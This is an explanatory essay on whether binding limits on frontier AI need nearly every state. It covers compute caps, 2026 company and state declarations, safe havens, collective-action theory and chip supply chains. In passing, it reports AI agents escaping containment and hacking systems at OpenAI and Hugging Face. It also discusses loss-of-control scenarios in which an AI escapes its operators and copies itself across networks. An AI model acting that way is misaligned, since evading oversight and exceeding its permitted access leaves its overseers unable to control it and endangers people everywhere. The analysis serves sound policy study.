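# Do limits on frontier AI need nearly every state to take part?

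## What limits on frontier AI are, and who accepts them now

Limits on frontier AI are rules that restrict how companies and governments build or release the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Which systems count as frontier changes over time, but they are usually the ones that took the most computation to develop. Supporters worry that these systems could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or could escape their operators' control. Developers can build data centers in many countries, so a limit that only some states adopt may just move the work to the others. People disagree about how many states must take part for a limit to work.

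### Training a model and running it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. In training, computers adjust these numbers step by step until the model predicts text, images or code well. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points, and the total for a whole training run is the model's training compute. For language models a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

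training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that the model reads during training. A model with one trillion parameters that reads 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to 10²⁶. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and then only that part counts.)

Work on this scale needs AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of multiplications at once. The usual standard for comparison is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak speed and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. Newer chips are faster and some rival ones are slower, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents, counting a chip with twice the capacity of an H100 as two. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 32,000 H100s 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 45 megawatts, as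 much as a small city. So many proposals focus on computation largely because it can be counted and a site of that size is hard to hide.

Running a finished model takes much less computation than training it. Each token requires roughly two operations per parameter, so a thousand-token answer from the same model takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or five seconds of one H100's time. The computation used in training could produce about 45 billion such answers. Unlike training, which is concentrated in a single burst of work, use is spread across many small jobs that can run anywhere someone has a copy of the parameters.

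The distinction between training a model and running it has become less clear. Developers now do part of the training by letting a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, which means running it many times. A model can also give better answers when it uses more compute on each question. A rule that counts only training compute will cover much, but not all, of what matters.

### The kinds of limit under discussion

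Four kinds come up again and again:

- A cap on training compute. For example, states agree that nobody on their territory may carry out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and inspectors check the large data centers.
- Licensing. A company that plans a large run must first show a regulator how it will secure the model and what it will do if something goes wrong. Without the license it may not start.
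- Required tests before release. Outside evaluators check, say, whether a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, and the company may not offer it to the public until it passes.
- A ban on some research. States could forbid experiments in which an AI system designs its own successor without human approval.

A law can use a compute threshold to impose duties rather than to cap training. Under the AI Act that the European Union adopted in 2024, a developer may train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP but has extra duties to assess and report its risks.

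The four kinds of limit also differ in how far one state can enforce them alone. A government can require tests of any model that a company sells in its territory, wherever it was trained. It cannot enforce a cap on chips in another country unless it has leverage over their owner or supplier. The number of states that join therefore matters most for caps and research bans.

### Two views on who must be bound

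A state that accepts an agreement is a party to it, and every other state is a non-party. An agreement's coverage is the share of the relevant chips, developers or capability that it reaches. On one view, a handful of parties is enough. Frontier training needs great numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can design or make, and engineers with experience that few teams have. If the states that host those companies and teams accept a limit, coverage is nearly complete, even though most governments have signed nothing. A non-party could permit frontier training and still lack the chips and engineers for it. More signatories might add legitimacy, but waiting for them would delay the agreement and do little for safety.

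The opposing view is that this concentration will not last. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less computation. Chips spread through sales, smuggling and new factories, and companies already rent computing power in data centers abroad. A training run that now takes the resources of a great power may come within reach of a middle-sized state, and any non-party could then host developers doing what the parties forbid. People who hold this view also worry that parties may give up their own restraint if they see a holdout, a state that refused an invitation to join, pull ahead.

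### Promises by companies

As of early December 2026, no binding global limit of any of the four kinds applies to frontier AI. There are voluntary promises and invitations to negotiate, many from that autumn.

In September the heads of leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called for slower frontier development. Mahmood's newspaper column *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (2026) attributes the call to AI agents escaping containment and hacking systems at OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, evidence of attempts to use Anthropic's Claude for bioweapons research, and growing public anxiety. By September 14 the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) had gathered expert assessments of what the Washington think tank called new commitments. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 17 to 20, 55% of Americans said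 slowing AI development would be good.

Mahmood doubts that much will come of it. He calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma because no company wants to slow down alone while it has huge capital costs and is moving toward a stock market listing. States face the same problem with one another.

On September 29, President Trump and six AI firms agreed to something milder than a slowdown, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and to ensure that their tools do not hack into systems "in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump used the same occasion to back a rapid expansion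 of data centers. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mahmood points out that the accord does not legally compel signatories to act.

### Declarations by groups of states

Governments without a leading developer of their own have asked for more. On September 21, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The countries included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. The count was 21 countries a day later, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

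The leaders called for mandatory tests and independent evaluation before release, which is the third kind of limit. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification (checking that others keep their word) and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This wording is cautious, because crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting but would not require anyone to stop training.

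The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Reports of its size differ because the list changed within a day. The first version, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), listed six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The Dutch government's copy of November 10, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but no longer includes Sakana AI of Tokyo, which leaves nine companies.

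The developers that signed committed to disclosing what their models can do and what risks they know of. They also promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and to build mechanisms to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. This last promise comes closest to a limit on training, but the text sets no level of risk at which a developer must shut a model down. The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, so what this promise requires depends on each state's law. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted the lack of shared risk limits and reported that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks teeth.

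Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed for themselves, so it covers frontier developers somewhat better than the list of countries suggests. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. The commitments are voluntary, so companies that signed can withdraw at any time.

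### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent would matter most, have been talking directly. Worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for their leaders' September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and the two sides agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the steps important because working groups can keep problems from escalating.

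The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The American term can mislead, because superintelligence in the technical literature means AI far beyond human ability, but Trump has told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". An American document about "SI safety" may therefore concern ordinary AI systems.

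Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said that the dialogue would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The clearest result that he reported afterwards was instead an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement concerns the use of AI by armed forces and would not limit AI training.

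BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This source is weaker than the others, and the phrase could cover anything from a hotline to a real restriction, so the report isn't good evidence that they agreed to a cap. The United States had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, listed chips and export controls among the disputes that remained open.

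Mahmood describes policy hawks in Washington who want to delay negotiating with China until the American lead over Chinese developers, which they put at six to twelve months, has grown to as much as two years. They expect that China would then prefer a quick deal to a worse one later. Mahmood sees a historical obstacle to this plan, because past arms control treaties between two powers came about when the two were roughly equal or when one had concluded that it could not win. His point about bilateral treaties does not apply to all arms control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 binds very unequal states and constrains the weaker ones more.

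### The United Nations

In Shenzhen, Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres, by contrast, said in June 2023 that he favored the idea of an international AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

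A newer idea is a treaty. By the end of September 2026, Singapore had proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, The Straits Times reported. A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves most detailed duties to later agreements, as the 1992 climate convention did. Guterres cannot impose one, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. If Trump's opposition holds, the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would not be a party.

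## What a safe haven is, and when a single one is enough to cause the harm

A treaty on frontier AI without the United States would leave most of the leading developers free to carry on. If the United States and China both join but a smaller state does not, the effect is harder to judge. It depends on what a developer could do in the smaller state and whether a single project there could harm people everywhere.

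### The conditions for a safe haven

A safe haven is a place where someone can carry out training that other states forbid. A place qualifies only if no binding rule forbids the training there, the developer can get enough chips, electricity and expertise, and no outside power is both able and willing to stop the work. Permission is common, since any government that has passed no law on AI training already gives it, but it is of little use without the other two conditions.

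A stricter limit on training rules out more of the dangerous work, but more places have enough chips to break it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would forbid every run above 10²⁴ FLOP. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and they set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. A 10²⁴ FLOP run needs a hundredth of the chips that a 10²⁶ FLOP run does, or about 320 H100s for 90 days. At the 2025 price they give, roughly $500,000 for 16, those chips would cost about $10 million.

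A state can become a haven quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a non-party that starts well behind and then acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit. The fastest-built frontier data center so far took about four months. Finke therefore suggests letting parties leave on four months' notice to stay ahead of such a newcomer.

Whether anyone would stop the work depends partly on political will. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over "ostensibly harmless activity" by a rival with nuclear weapons. They add that either might take the risk if the rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. By then it might be too late. A nuclear-armed state that had plenty of chips and stayed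 outside the agreement would be the hardest haven to close.

### Government programs, hosted developers and secret sites

Some havens would exist because a government wants the technology for its own army or economy. Treaty membership helps a good deal here, because it binds the government that would otherwise build the system. But a government that badly wants such a system is among the least likely to sign.

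Other governments may have no AI ambitions of their own but welcome foreign developers for the investment, much as some states attract companies with low taxes or lenient ship registration. In a post on MIRI's proposed agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that organizations in party states would move research to such places and that researchers would follow. So few people can advance frontier AI that even a handful of moves could matter. Bringing the host into the agreement works well against this kind of haven too, because a member has to turn the developers away. Such a host may also need little inducement to join, since it would be giving up income rather than a weapon.

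A secret site inside a state that has joined the agreement is a different problem, because getting more states to sign would not remove it. Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout the 1980s and ran a secret weapons program anyway. Scher and colleagues list countries outside the agreement and covert projects backed by member states as separate ways it might fail. Inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers might find such a site.

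Wider membership has some indirect effect on secret sites. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that non-parties give a cheating party somewhere to collaborate unobserved, and that watching many of them is expensive. But a reluctant state pressured to sign might join, keep its program and hide it, and other states would then know less about the work than when it was in the open.

### What "universal" can mean

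People who say that a limit on frontier AI must be universal may mean that nearly every government must sign it. They may instead mean that it must cover nearly all frontier AI, whoever has signed. Or they may mean that the parties must be able to stop forbidden training anywhere, including in states that have not signed.

The share of states that join a treaty can differ widely from the share of frontier AI capacity it covers. Finke works with a scenario in which China and the members of NATO sign. Those 33 states are about one in six members of the United Nations, yet Finke assumes that the states left outside would have much less capacity for frontier development. He calls this scenario pessimistic and thinks it likelier that every state able to house frontier development would join under pressure from the others. Coverage would then be complete, even though more than a hundred governments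 might not have joined. A treaty with 190 parties that lacked the United States and China would include nearly every state but leave much of the capacity for frontier development uncovered.

A clause in one draft treaty on superintelligence shows how a treaty can affect states that haven't joined it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes the clause, which says each party must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by other parties to prevent development in non-party states. The legal duty falls only on the parties, even though the measures are aimed at states outside the treaty.

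This distinction resolves an apparent contradiction in MIRI's position. Scher and colleagues write that a halt "must extend to all countries", which sounds like a demand for signatures, but they also say that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could bring in other potential developers or suppress their work. The MIRI Technical Governance Team says more bluntly that partial adoption can succeed if the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and remote access to them. So MIRI is fairly close to those who would bind only a few states, though it expects those few to put much more pressure on everyone else. Many governments would object to a rule they had no part in making.

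### Weakest links, totals and best shots

Economists assess how many states must contribute to a public good by looking at how the states' efforts combine. A public good, such as a stable climate, is something that everyone can enjoy once it exists and that one person's use does not diminish. Suppose that three states make efforts of 5, 5 and 1. In a summed-effort problem, the result is the total, 11. In a best-shot problem, the result is the largest effort, 5. In a weakest-link problem, the smallest effort sets the result for everyone at 1.

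Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global problems this way, and Anomaly (2009) goes through its examples in *Book Review*. One country with a good missile system could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Climate change depends on total emissions, so Monaco and Montenegro can stay out of an agreement without undermining it. Polio is a weakest-link case, because eradication fails if the virus survives in a single country.

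Who has to take part therefore depends on the type of problem. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that great powers may act as a "privileged group", with enough resources and enough to gain that they supply a good whatever others do. Such a group can supply a best-shot good, and often one that depends on total effort if the group is large enough. It can't supply a weakest-link good unless it can also control what the others do.

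AI poses more than one type of collective action problem. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, separates problems that depend on one actor from problems that depend on several. Research into safe methods is close to a best-shot problem, as AI Impacts (2016) argued, because everyone could use a method that one team had found. Barrett classes nuclear non-proliferation and bans on some biotechnology research separately, as mutual restraint, where success depends on countries not doing something. Restraint is a weakest-link problem if a single breach does all the harm, and a summed-effort problem if each breach does a little.

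In a weakest-link problem, a state gains nothing by shirking if it knows that its own lapse would ruin it along with everyone else. Theory therefore predicts that people will free-ride (leave the effort to others) least in weakest-link problems and most in best-shot ones. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reported experiments that strongly confirmed this. If every government agreed that one frontier project could end in catastrophe, few would need persuading to hold back. But governments disagree about the danger, and some may think the prize is worth the risk.

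### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement alone can produce a haven, even if everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a number of agents, each of whom can take some step that affects all the others. Each wants to take it only if it would benefit everyone. The step has a true value V*, which nobody knows, and each agent sees V* plus a random error of its own. If V* is negative, an agent will still misjudge it as positive with some probability p. All N agents hold back with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

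P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, one agent on its own acts wrongly about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. The group acts too often, even though no agent is selfish or biased, because the agent with the most optimistic estimate decides, and the most optimistic of many estimates tends to be too high.

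The paper gives the example of wild rabbits in nineteenth-century Australia. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, expecting little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss a remedy in which individuals defer to the law, but they note that it fails across borders. Where no international law applies, deferring to national laws only moves the problem from individuals to nations, because the nation with the most optimistic view of a project is the most likely to permit it. A cautious agent can also raise its own threshold for acting without any treaty. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent in a group of four should act only if it estimates the value at more than 1, while an agent alone would need only a positive estimate. But this works as intended only if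 the others know that they are in such a situation and do the same.

Rendall and colleagues apply the curse to AI and expect the least cautious developer to determine the outcome. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks). Several of the projects were run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The survey shows that the wish to build such systems is widespread, but its count is a poor estimate of N because most projects with that aim have far too few chips for a frontier training run.

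A serious objection to using the curse as an argument for conformity is that much of what people now call progress began with dissenters whom their contemporaries would have stopped. Bostrom and colleagues admit this but answer, in part, that people remember the dissenters who turned out to be right. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes the admission. For frontier AI, the dispute depends on the sign and size of V*. People who expect more powerful systems to do great good will be glad that some country is willing to go ahead. Past inventions will not reassure those who think a mistake could be irreversible, because most of those inventions left people time to correct their errors.

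The curse also works in reverse. If a step needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic participant can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of treaties that take effect only once all signatories have ratified them. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force. If a limit on frontier AI took effect only after every state had signed, any one state could keep it from taking effect for all the others.

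### Which harms one haven could cause

Loss of control fits the weakest-link pattern best. An AI system that escaped its operators and copied itself across networks would not stay in one country. The MIRI Technical Governance Team writes that it "only takes one uncautious non-party AI project" to undo the sacrifice of every party. This is true only if the project reaches a dangerous level of capability and the rest of the world cannot contain the resulting system. States with much stronger AI of their own might contain it, but a cap makes that harder to rely on because it holds back the parties while the outsider catches up.

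Whether a single haven is enough to cause the harm from misuse depends on the kind of attack. If a model from a haven helped someone make a contagious pathogen, one release of that pathogen could cause a pandemic. Most cyberattacks do limited damage individually, so the total depends on how many attackers have good tools, and closing half of the sources would help. Defenses vary too, since one country's vaccine may protect everyone but every hospital has to secure its own computers. Economists call the cases in between "weaker-link" cases, where the smallest contributions matter most but others still count. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that in such cases states can reach arrangements that improve on what each would do alone and need no outside enforcer.

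Job loss depends much less on a single haven. Scher and colleagues include rapid automation among the dangers that a halt would reduce, and governments have reason to fear mass unemployment. But a French employer can replace its staff with a model trained abroad only if French law lets it use the model. France could forbid or tax that use without the consent of the state where the model was trained. French firms might then lose business to competitors that automate, and this pressure grows with the number and size of the economies that allow such automation. Job loss is therefore a summed-effort problem, in which one small non-party does not matter much.

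An agreement could therefore need very different members depending on what its parties fear. If they fear unemployment, domestic rules on AI use and an understanding among the large economies would address most of the problem. The argument that nearly every state must take part rests on the risks of loss of control and the worst kinds of misuse.

### The case for binding nearly every state

Stated in full, the argument for universality has three premises:

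1. One project anywhere can harm everyone.
2. Many states could host such a project.
3. The parties cannot stop non-parties by other means.

If all three are true, any capable state left outside can defeat the agreement, so the agreement has to bind nearly all of them.

The first premise is a judgment more about AI risk than about diplomacy. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of AI advances causing human extinction at around 10%. That is enough for their argument because they consider even that much risk intolerable. A reader who puts the risk close to zero has no reason, at least on this ground, to worry about one distant data center.

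Whether the second premise holds depends largely on the date. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China with no wider enforcement would gain more time, but they thought the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. These estimates are for reaching the frontier of that time, and they say it is unclear how far beyond it superintelligence lies. Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. So someone can accept that very few states could host a dangerous project today and still want a treaty that could handle many such states.

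MIRI's own team rejects the third premise, at least for most states. It expects export controls, sanctions and, in extreme cases, sabotage to deal with states that don't join. The doubts that Rendall and colleagues raise about force apply mainly to nuclear powers. Together, these positions suggest that consent is indispensable only from states that could host a dangerous project and that nobody could prevent from doing so. A capable state that depends on imported chips may be manageable even if it doesn't sign, and a state without the capacity for such a project poses no danger, however defiant it is. More states would become indispensable only if the means to run such a project became so cheap that outside pressure no longer worked.

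### Adding up small chances

The formula for the unilateralist's curse also shows roughly how the risk depends on the number of states outside an agreement. If there are n such states, and each has a chance p of hosting a project that causes worldwide harm while the agreement lasts, the chance that at least one does so is P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Nobody has measured p, so the figures here are only illustrations.

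We can break p into steps that match the conditions for a haven. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of obtaining the means, a 40% chance of permitting the work if it has them, a 50% chance that nobody stops it, and a 20% chance that the project then does worldwide harm. The product is 2%. With twenty such states, the chance that at least one causes the harm is 33%. With three states at 10% each, it is 27%, nearly as much. A state with no capacity has a p of zero, so any number of these states add nothing to the risk, and recruiting them does not reduce it.

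Recruiting a state reduces the total risk most where p is high. If one of the three states at 10% joins and keeps its word, the total falls from 27% to 19%. If one of the twenty joins, it falls only from 33% to 32%. Ten of the twenty would have to join to bring it down to 18%. The parties could get the same result with no new members if controls on chips halved every outsider's chance of obtaining the means.

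All of this assumes that each state's risk is independent of the others', which is often false. For example, all twenty outsiders might be held back by the same export controls, which have a one in ten chance of failing. Each state has a 20% chance of causing the harm if the controls fail and none if they hold. The average for each state is still 2%, but the total is now about 10% instead of 33%, because the harm can happen only if the controls fail. The parties would then do better to focus on that one safeguard than on a long list of governments.

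One project can also lead to others. If states see an outsider close to superintelligence and doubt that anyone can stop it, the MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that states with their own chips may abandon the agreement and race. Each project then makes the next more likely, so an estimate that treats them as independent is too low.

The assumption also fails if developers can move. Suppose ten of the twenty states join, and the developers who would have worked there move to the other ten. The chance for each remaining state then rises from 2% to about 4%, and the total stays at 33%. Recruiting half of the possible hosts would achieve almost nothing unless the parties could also stop developers from leaving or prevent them from getting the chips.

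## The argument that binding a few states is enough

The argument that a few parties are enough depends on four premises: training a dangerous model takes a huge number of AI chips; most of those chips are in one country and belong to a few companies; one to three firms control each of several critical steps in making new chips; and few people have ever run training on that scale.

### How many chips a frontier run takes

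The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. About 160,000 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed could do that much computation in 90 days, and they would have cost around $5 billion at 2025 prices. Newer runs are probably larger, because Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, but several leading developers have stopped publishing the details. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

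Sums like these exclude nearly every company and most governments, but a treaty's limit could be far below the frontier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, counts about 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, enough for about a hundred runs the size of Grok 4's at once. A run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose needs only 320 chips, so the same stock could carry out more than 50,000 at once. The concentration of chips therefore helps a coalition enforce a high limit much more than a low one.

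### Where the chips are and who owns them

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives national estimates from October 2026. Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The researchers rely on customs records, which work well here because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then export them. The American share seems to be rising. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same research, gives 78% for the first half of 2026. (It wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so I'd trust its other details a little less.)

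Ownership is about as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. That implies a world stock of about 20 million, somewhat above Stanford's count, which suggests how rough all these numbers are.

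The 72% covers chips located in the United States, whoever owns them, while the 71% covers chips that five American companies own in any country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American cloud companies often build data centers abroad, and that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the chips they use. A data center in Norway might therefore belong to a company in Seattle and be used to train a model for a client in San Francisco.

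This partly helps the case for a small agreement. About 18% of the compute went to countries other than the United States and China. If that share also holds for Stanford's total, these countries have roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, and American law could reach any that American firms own. But Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, warn that a government doesn't gain control over part of the AI industry just because its firms supply it or because the work takes place on its territory. They mapped both kinds of connection and found that Swiss firms hold nine positions in the supply chain while Switzerland hosts one, and that Vietnamese firms hold one while Vietnam hosts four. A host country determined to defy an American owner could seize the site, though it would then have to run it without the owner's engineers or spare parts.

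Estimates of China's share vary because researchers count different things. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total in Epoch AI's ownership data, which leave out smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. The customs-based estimate is 10%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (spring 2025) put China at 15% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its dataset. 何 reports that China's share is 18% by number of chips, but many of those chips are weak. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for China as lower bounds because outsiders can see little of its infrastructure. On any of these measures, China is far behind the United States but has much more than a typical non-party could assemble.

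### How an AI chip is made

The supply chain matters more than the existing stock if an agreement is to last, because it determines who can get more chips. It has five main steps:

1. An American company designs the chip. Nvidia's designs provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, by Stanford's count, and those of Google and Amazon much of the rest. Engineers lay out the circuits with specialized software, most of it from the American firms Cadence and Synopsys.
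2. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Its most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose very short wavelength allows very small transistors. No other company makes them. Each costs over $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy.
3. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. It makes nearly all leading AI chips. A TSMC expansion in the United States began operating in 2025, but most of the work remains in Taiwan.
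4. SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea, and Micron, in the United States, make high-bandwidth memory. They stack memory dies on top of one another so that data can reach the logic die fast enough to keep it busy.
5. TSMC packages the logic and memory together on a base with thousands of tiny wires. In 2025 four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's capacity for this kind of packaging, Epoch AI found, and over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory by value.

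A newcomer needs all five steps, so a coalition has to block only one. A state with excellent chip designers but no access to TSMC could not turn its designs into chips. In principle, the Netherlands alone could stop a new factory for the most advanced chips, and South Korea and the United States together could cut off nearly all the best memory. CNAS (2026), from a Washington security think tank, notes that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build and concludes that the current shortage gives the United States more leverage. CNAS makes this point about American export policy, but a treaty's members could use the same leverage.

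Chipmakers also depend on China. Ruberry (2026) reported in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5% of the equipment and materials US chipmakers buy originate there. China also has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, so it could retaliate against suppliers who cut it off. It would probably lose more than the United States in such a fight, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks. Few other states have comparable means of retaliation, which is one reason to treat China as a separate case.

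### China's own chips

China is the only state outside this American-led chain that makes AI chips in large numbers. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their total computing power would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The upper end of the uncertainty range is 6%. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed higher production (two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027) and still put Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

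Memory is currently the tightest constraint. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use a slower kind, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

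More memory would not close the gap, because current export rules keep Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, from buying ASML's most advanced machines. SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and more expensive, and its transistors are still only about half as dense as TSMC's. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030. Software is a problem too. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

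These figures support a small agreement in one respect. If China, the second-largest AI power, can make only a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's output with a huge state-backed effort, then Brazil or Turkey is not going to build an independent supply of AI chips within a few years. The figures don't show that an agreement could work without China.

### The people who can train frontier models

The evidence on expertise is weaker, because AI researchers are more spread out than AI chips. Stanford HAI reports a count of AI authors and inventors from the data firm Zeki, based on papers, datasets and models. In 2025 the United States had 220,520, India 50,460, Germany 48,520, the United Kingdom 34,370 and Canada 31,450. The American share is about 42% of the total for the 21 countries listed, but Zeki's data leave out China, so the true American share is lower.

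However, most of those people have never worked on a frontier training run. The relevant skills include keeping tens of thousands of chips working together for months and knowing which of many plausible methods still work at a larger scale. People learn them mainly inside a few companies. Nobody seems to have published a count of people with these skills by country, but the number of models each country produces gives a rough indication. Of the notable models of 2025 that Stanford HAI lists by country, 50 came from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so these figures probably understate how concentrated the skills are.

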